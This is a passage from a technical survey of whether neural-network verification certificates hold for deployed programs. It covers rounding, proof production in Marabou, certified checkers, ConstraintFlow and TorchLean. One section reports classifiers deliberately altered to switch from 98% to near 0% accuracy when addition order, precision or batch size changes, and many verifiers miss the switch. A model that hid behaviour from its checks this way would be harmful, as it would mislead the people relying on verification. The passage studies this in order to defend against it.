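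One way to make the certificate hold for the deployed network is to account for rounding in the proof, by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds also have to allow for rounding in the deployed program, which depends on the algorithm it uses. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their guarantees cover. Another option is to verify in exact arithmetic, but the certificate would then apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

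The third is to restrict the network to coarse numbers. If all activations and weights are multiples of 0.1, every weighted sum is a multiple of 0.01. As long as the computed sum is wrong by less than 0.005, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 0.01 gives the exact answer. The verifier and the deployed program then get the same results. The drawback is that the network has to work well with such coarse values, and in 2020 researchers knew much less about training and verifying networks of this kind.

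### Networks built to behave differently once deployed

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every result the deployed program might return. Careful rounding inside the verifier provides only theoretical soundness.

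For the two sums above, interval arithmetic in the first order gives exactly 2, because no step needs rounding. This bound is correct for the exact sum, but it excludes the 0 that the second order produces. In the second order, interval arithmetic has to round outwards and gives a range from 0 to 4, which contains both results. Szász and colleagues prove that if the deployed program may add standard floating-point numbers in any order, there are always some numbers and an order for which the bound excludes the program's result.

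They then altered an MNIST classifier so that its accuracy was either 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on the arithmetic used to run it. One version switched between the two when PyTorch, running on a graphics processor, processed ten images at a time instead of one.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including several based on CROWN, on 100 images for each altered network. The table shows how many configurations missed the hidden behaviour. The environments differed in software library, processor and number of images per batch.

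| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Precision other than the verifier's | one of the two precisions, by design | 10 of 10 |

These networks were designed to deceive, so the results don't show that certificates often fail for honestly trained networks. The results matter most to someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier, because that network could pass verification and still misbehave on the buyer's hardware.

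Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the deployment environment. If the program always adds in the same order, with known precision and rounding, a verifier can compute its bounds in that order and be practically sound. If the order can vary, the verifier needs the largest and smallest results that any order can give, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these is NP-hard. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors are easier to bound, but do not present a practically sound verifier.

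In principle, one could instead verify the low-level code that runs the network, using tools made for ordinary software. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the size and complexity of neural network code still limit these tools.

### Proofs that a simpler program can check

Verifiers also have bugs and rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to write out a proof whenever it reports that a property holds. The proof is a tree in which each branching splits the problem into cases for one neuron, and each leaf shows that its case contains no violation.

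For example, on the square of radius 0.8 around (1, −1) in the example network, one split on v12 proved that z, the input of v21, is always positive. Each leaf of that proof multiplies the bounds x1 ≥ 0.2 and −x2 ≥ 0.2 by fixed numbers and adds the results:

```
v12 off:  z = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·(−x2) ≥ 0.5·0.2 + 0.5·0.2 = 0.2
v12 on:   z = 0.3·x1 + 0.7·(−x2) ≥ 0.3·0.2 + 0.7·0.2 = 0.2
```

A violation would need z ≤ 0, so both leaves give a contradiction. The proof needs to record only the split and the multipliers, 0.5 and 0.5 for one leaf and 0.3 and 0.7 for the other. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. The verifier needs a linear programming algorithm to find them, but the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that every split covers both states of its neuron.

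In tests on 113 true properties of the ACAS Xu networks, Isac and colleagues found that recording proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and that checking a proof took 66.5% less time than finding it. They had to switch off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because the proof format did not cover them yet, so the 5.7% does not include any extra running time from losing those methods. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still describes proof production as compatible with only some of the verifier's features.

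The proofs of the 113 properties needed more than 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 each. A leaf can contain a multiplier for every neuron's equation, and these networks have about 300 neurons, so an average proof may hold around four million numbers for a network with only 13,000 weights. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the number of splits, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

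The checker rejected 77 of the 1.46 million leaves, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. Isac and colleagues passed these to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic. cvc5 confirmed all 77 in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's verdicts on them were right although its proofs were faulty. General-purpose solvers are very slow on whole networks, but cvc5 had to settle only these few small cases.

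The original checker is a C++ program that also uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They proved that the checker uses Farkas' lemma correctly and that a split on a ReLU covers every case. They also proved the eight rules that Marabou uses to derive one bound on a ReLU from another. They left proving the whole program correct for future work.

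This extra assurance made checking much slower. On 90 properties of a robot navigation network, the new checker averaged about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ version. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the checker easier to prove correct, so a faster version may be possible.

A checked proof of this kind rules out errors in Marabou's search. But it applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed program can still invalidate the conclusion.

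### Proving a bounding rule for every network

If we can show that a method always produces correct proofs, we don't need to check each proof separately. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates this for bound propagation. A developer writes the rules for each operation in a small language called ConstraintFlow, and a program called ProveSound turns the soundness of each rule into a formula for an automatic solver to check. The rules of DeepPoly take only 20 lines in this language.

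One of these rules is the top edge of the triangle around an undecided ReLU. It is sound if the following statement holds for all numbers l, u and z:

```
if l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u, then max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
```

If z ≤ 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is not negative. If z > 0, the inequality reduces to l·(z − u) ≥ 0, which is true because neither factor is positive. If a developer had written u·z/(u − l) by mistake, a solver could refute this rule with l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the bound is 0.5 but the neuron outputs 1.

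DeepPoly's rule for weighted sums is harder to verify because it substitutes bounds backwards through an unknown number of layers. ProveSound represents only the neurons that the rule refers to, with symbols in place of their values and weights. Singh and colleagues prove that checking this small symbolic network is enough to prove the rule sound for networks with any number of layers.

The method is similar in role to the induction over layers that proved interval bounds correct, but here a solver proves each new rule correct. The proof covers only the mathematics of the rule. The commonly used libraries that apply such rules are large programs, which may contain bugs or rounding errors absent from the 20-line description.

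### One network with several meanings

George and colleagues try to connect these steps by defining the network inside Lean. In TorchLean, a user can write, train and run a network in a style similar to PyTorch. Each tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions) has its shape as part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that combines tensors whose shapes don't fit. The user also has to spread biases across a table explicitly instead of relying on a hidden convention. A programmer could presumably still name the wrong side of a square table like the one above, since both choices have the same shape.

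TorchLean translates the network into a computation graph, a list of basic operations in which each one uses only the inputs and earlier results. The same graph can then be evaluated with different kinds of numbers. For the operation −0.5·v11 + 0.1·v12 in the example network, this gives:

```
exact real numbers, at (3, 2):                     0
single precision, rounding after each step:        0
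intervals, on the square of radius 0.8 at (1, −1): [−1.80, −0.04]
```

Lean proofs connect these meanings. One proof shows, by induction over the list of operations, that the computed intervals contain the exact values. TorchLean models single-precision arithmetic bit by bit. George and colleagues prove that each basic operation in this model returns the exact result, rounded, unless a number becomes too large to store.

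A faster external tool can supply a certificate containing bounds and the values of α and β that α,β-CROWN optimises. The checker recomputes each step on the graph and rejects the certificate if the bounds don't match, so an error in the external tool doesn't make the theorem false.

### What TorchLean has checked so far

The main test used 30 robustness queries in the competition's format, on fully connected MNIST networks. The table compares bounds from an external tool with those that the Lean program computed and checked.

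| Where the program ran | Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | linear bounds | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | linear bounds with tuned α | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External, ordinary processor | linear bounds with tuned α | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External, graphics processor | linear bounds with tuned α | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The external results count as theorems in TorchLean only after the Lean checker has replayed them, and the 13 in the table are unchecked. Even the six Lean results depend on more than Lean's core. To save time, the program used the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, which can't be reasoned about in Lean's logic. An unverified Python script also converted the network and property files before Lean read them.

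A second test used a linear classifier for 64-pixel images of digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of them against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. This is an easy case because a linear classifier has no hidden layers and so no neurons to split.

The bit-by-bit model of single precision is far slower. In one stage of training a neural controller, a search for violations took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean and 0.015 seconds in Python, so the model is useful for examining small calculations but impractical for running large networks. George and colleagues also bound how closely a network satisfies a differential equation. TorchLean can train and run language models and image generators too, but those examples don't certify anything about the models.

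The proofs don't cover fast execution on graphics processors. TorchLean defines what each operation should compute, and users have to assume, or test, that the processor's code agrees with that definition. George and colleagues state such assumptions explicitly, including the order in which a processor adds numbers. Users can then see which facts about the hardware the certificate depends on, although the problem that Szász and colleagues describe remains.

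### Proof assistants and larger networks

In 2023, Achim Brucker and Amy Stell took a more direct approach with a prototype that imports a trained network into the proof assistant Isabelle and states and proves its properties there. Their example was a network that recognises digits on a dot-matrix display. Working inside Isabelle avoids trusting an external verifier, but Isabelle then has to do the verification itself, which suits only small networks. TorchLean can leave the search to faster tools and check what they find. Both approaches still depend on a correct import when the network was trained elsewhere.

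A proof assistant also lets other proofs use the result. In the example of the car in a crosswind, Agda has to accept Marabou's result for the lemma about the controller without checking it. If Agda could check Marabou's proof, the induction over time would no longer depend on Marabou being correct.

Proof assistants do not help verifiers reach larger networks. A checker can confirm a certificate only after a verifier has found it, and checking can take longer than finding it, as it did in Imandra. For now, developers can get a machine-checked guarantee for a small controller, or a stronger verifier's unchecked result for a larger network. In both cases they still need evidence that the deployed hardware computes the function the proof assumes.
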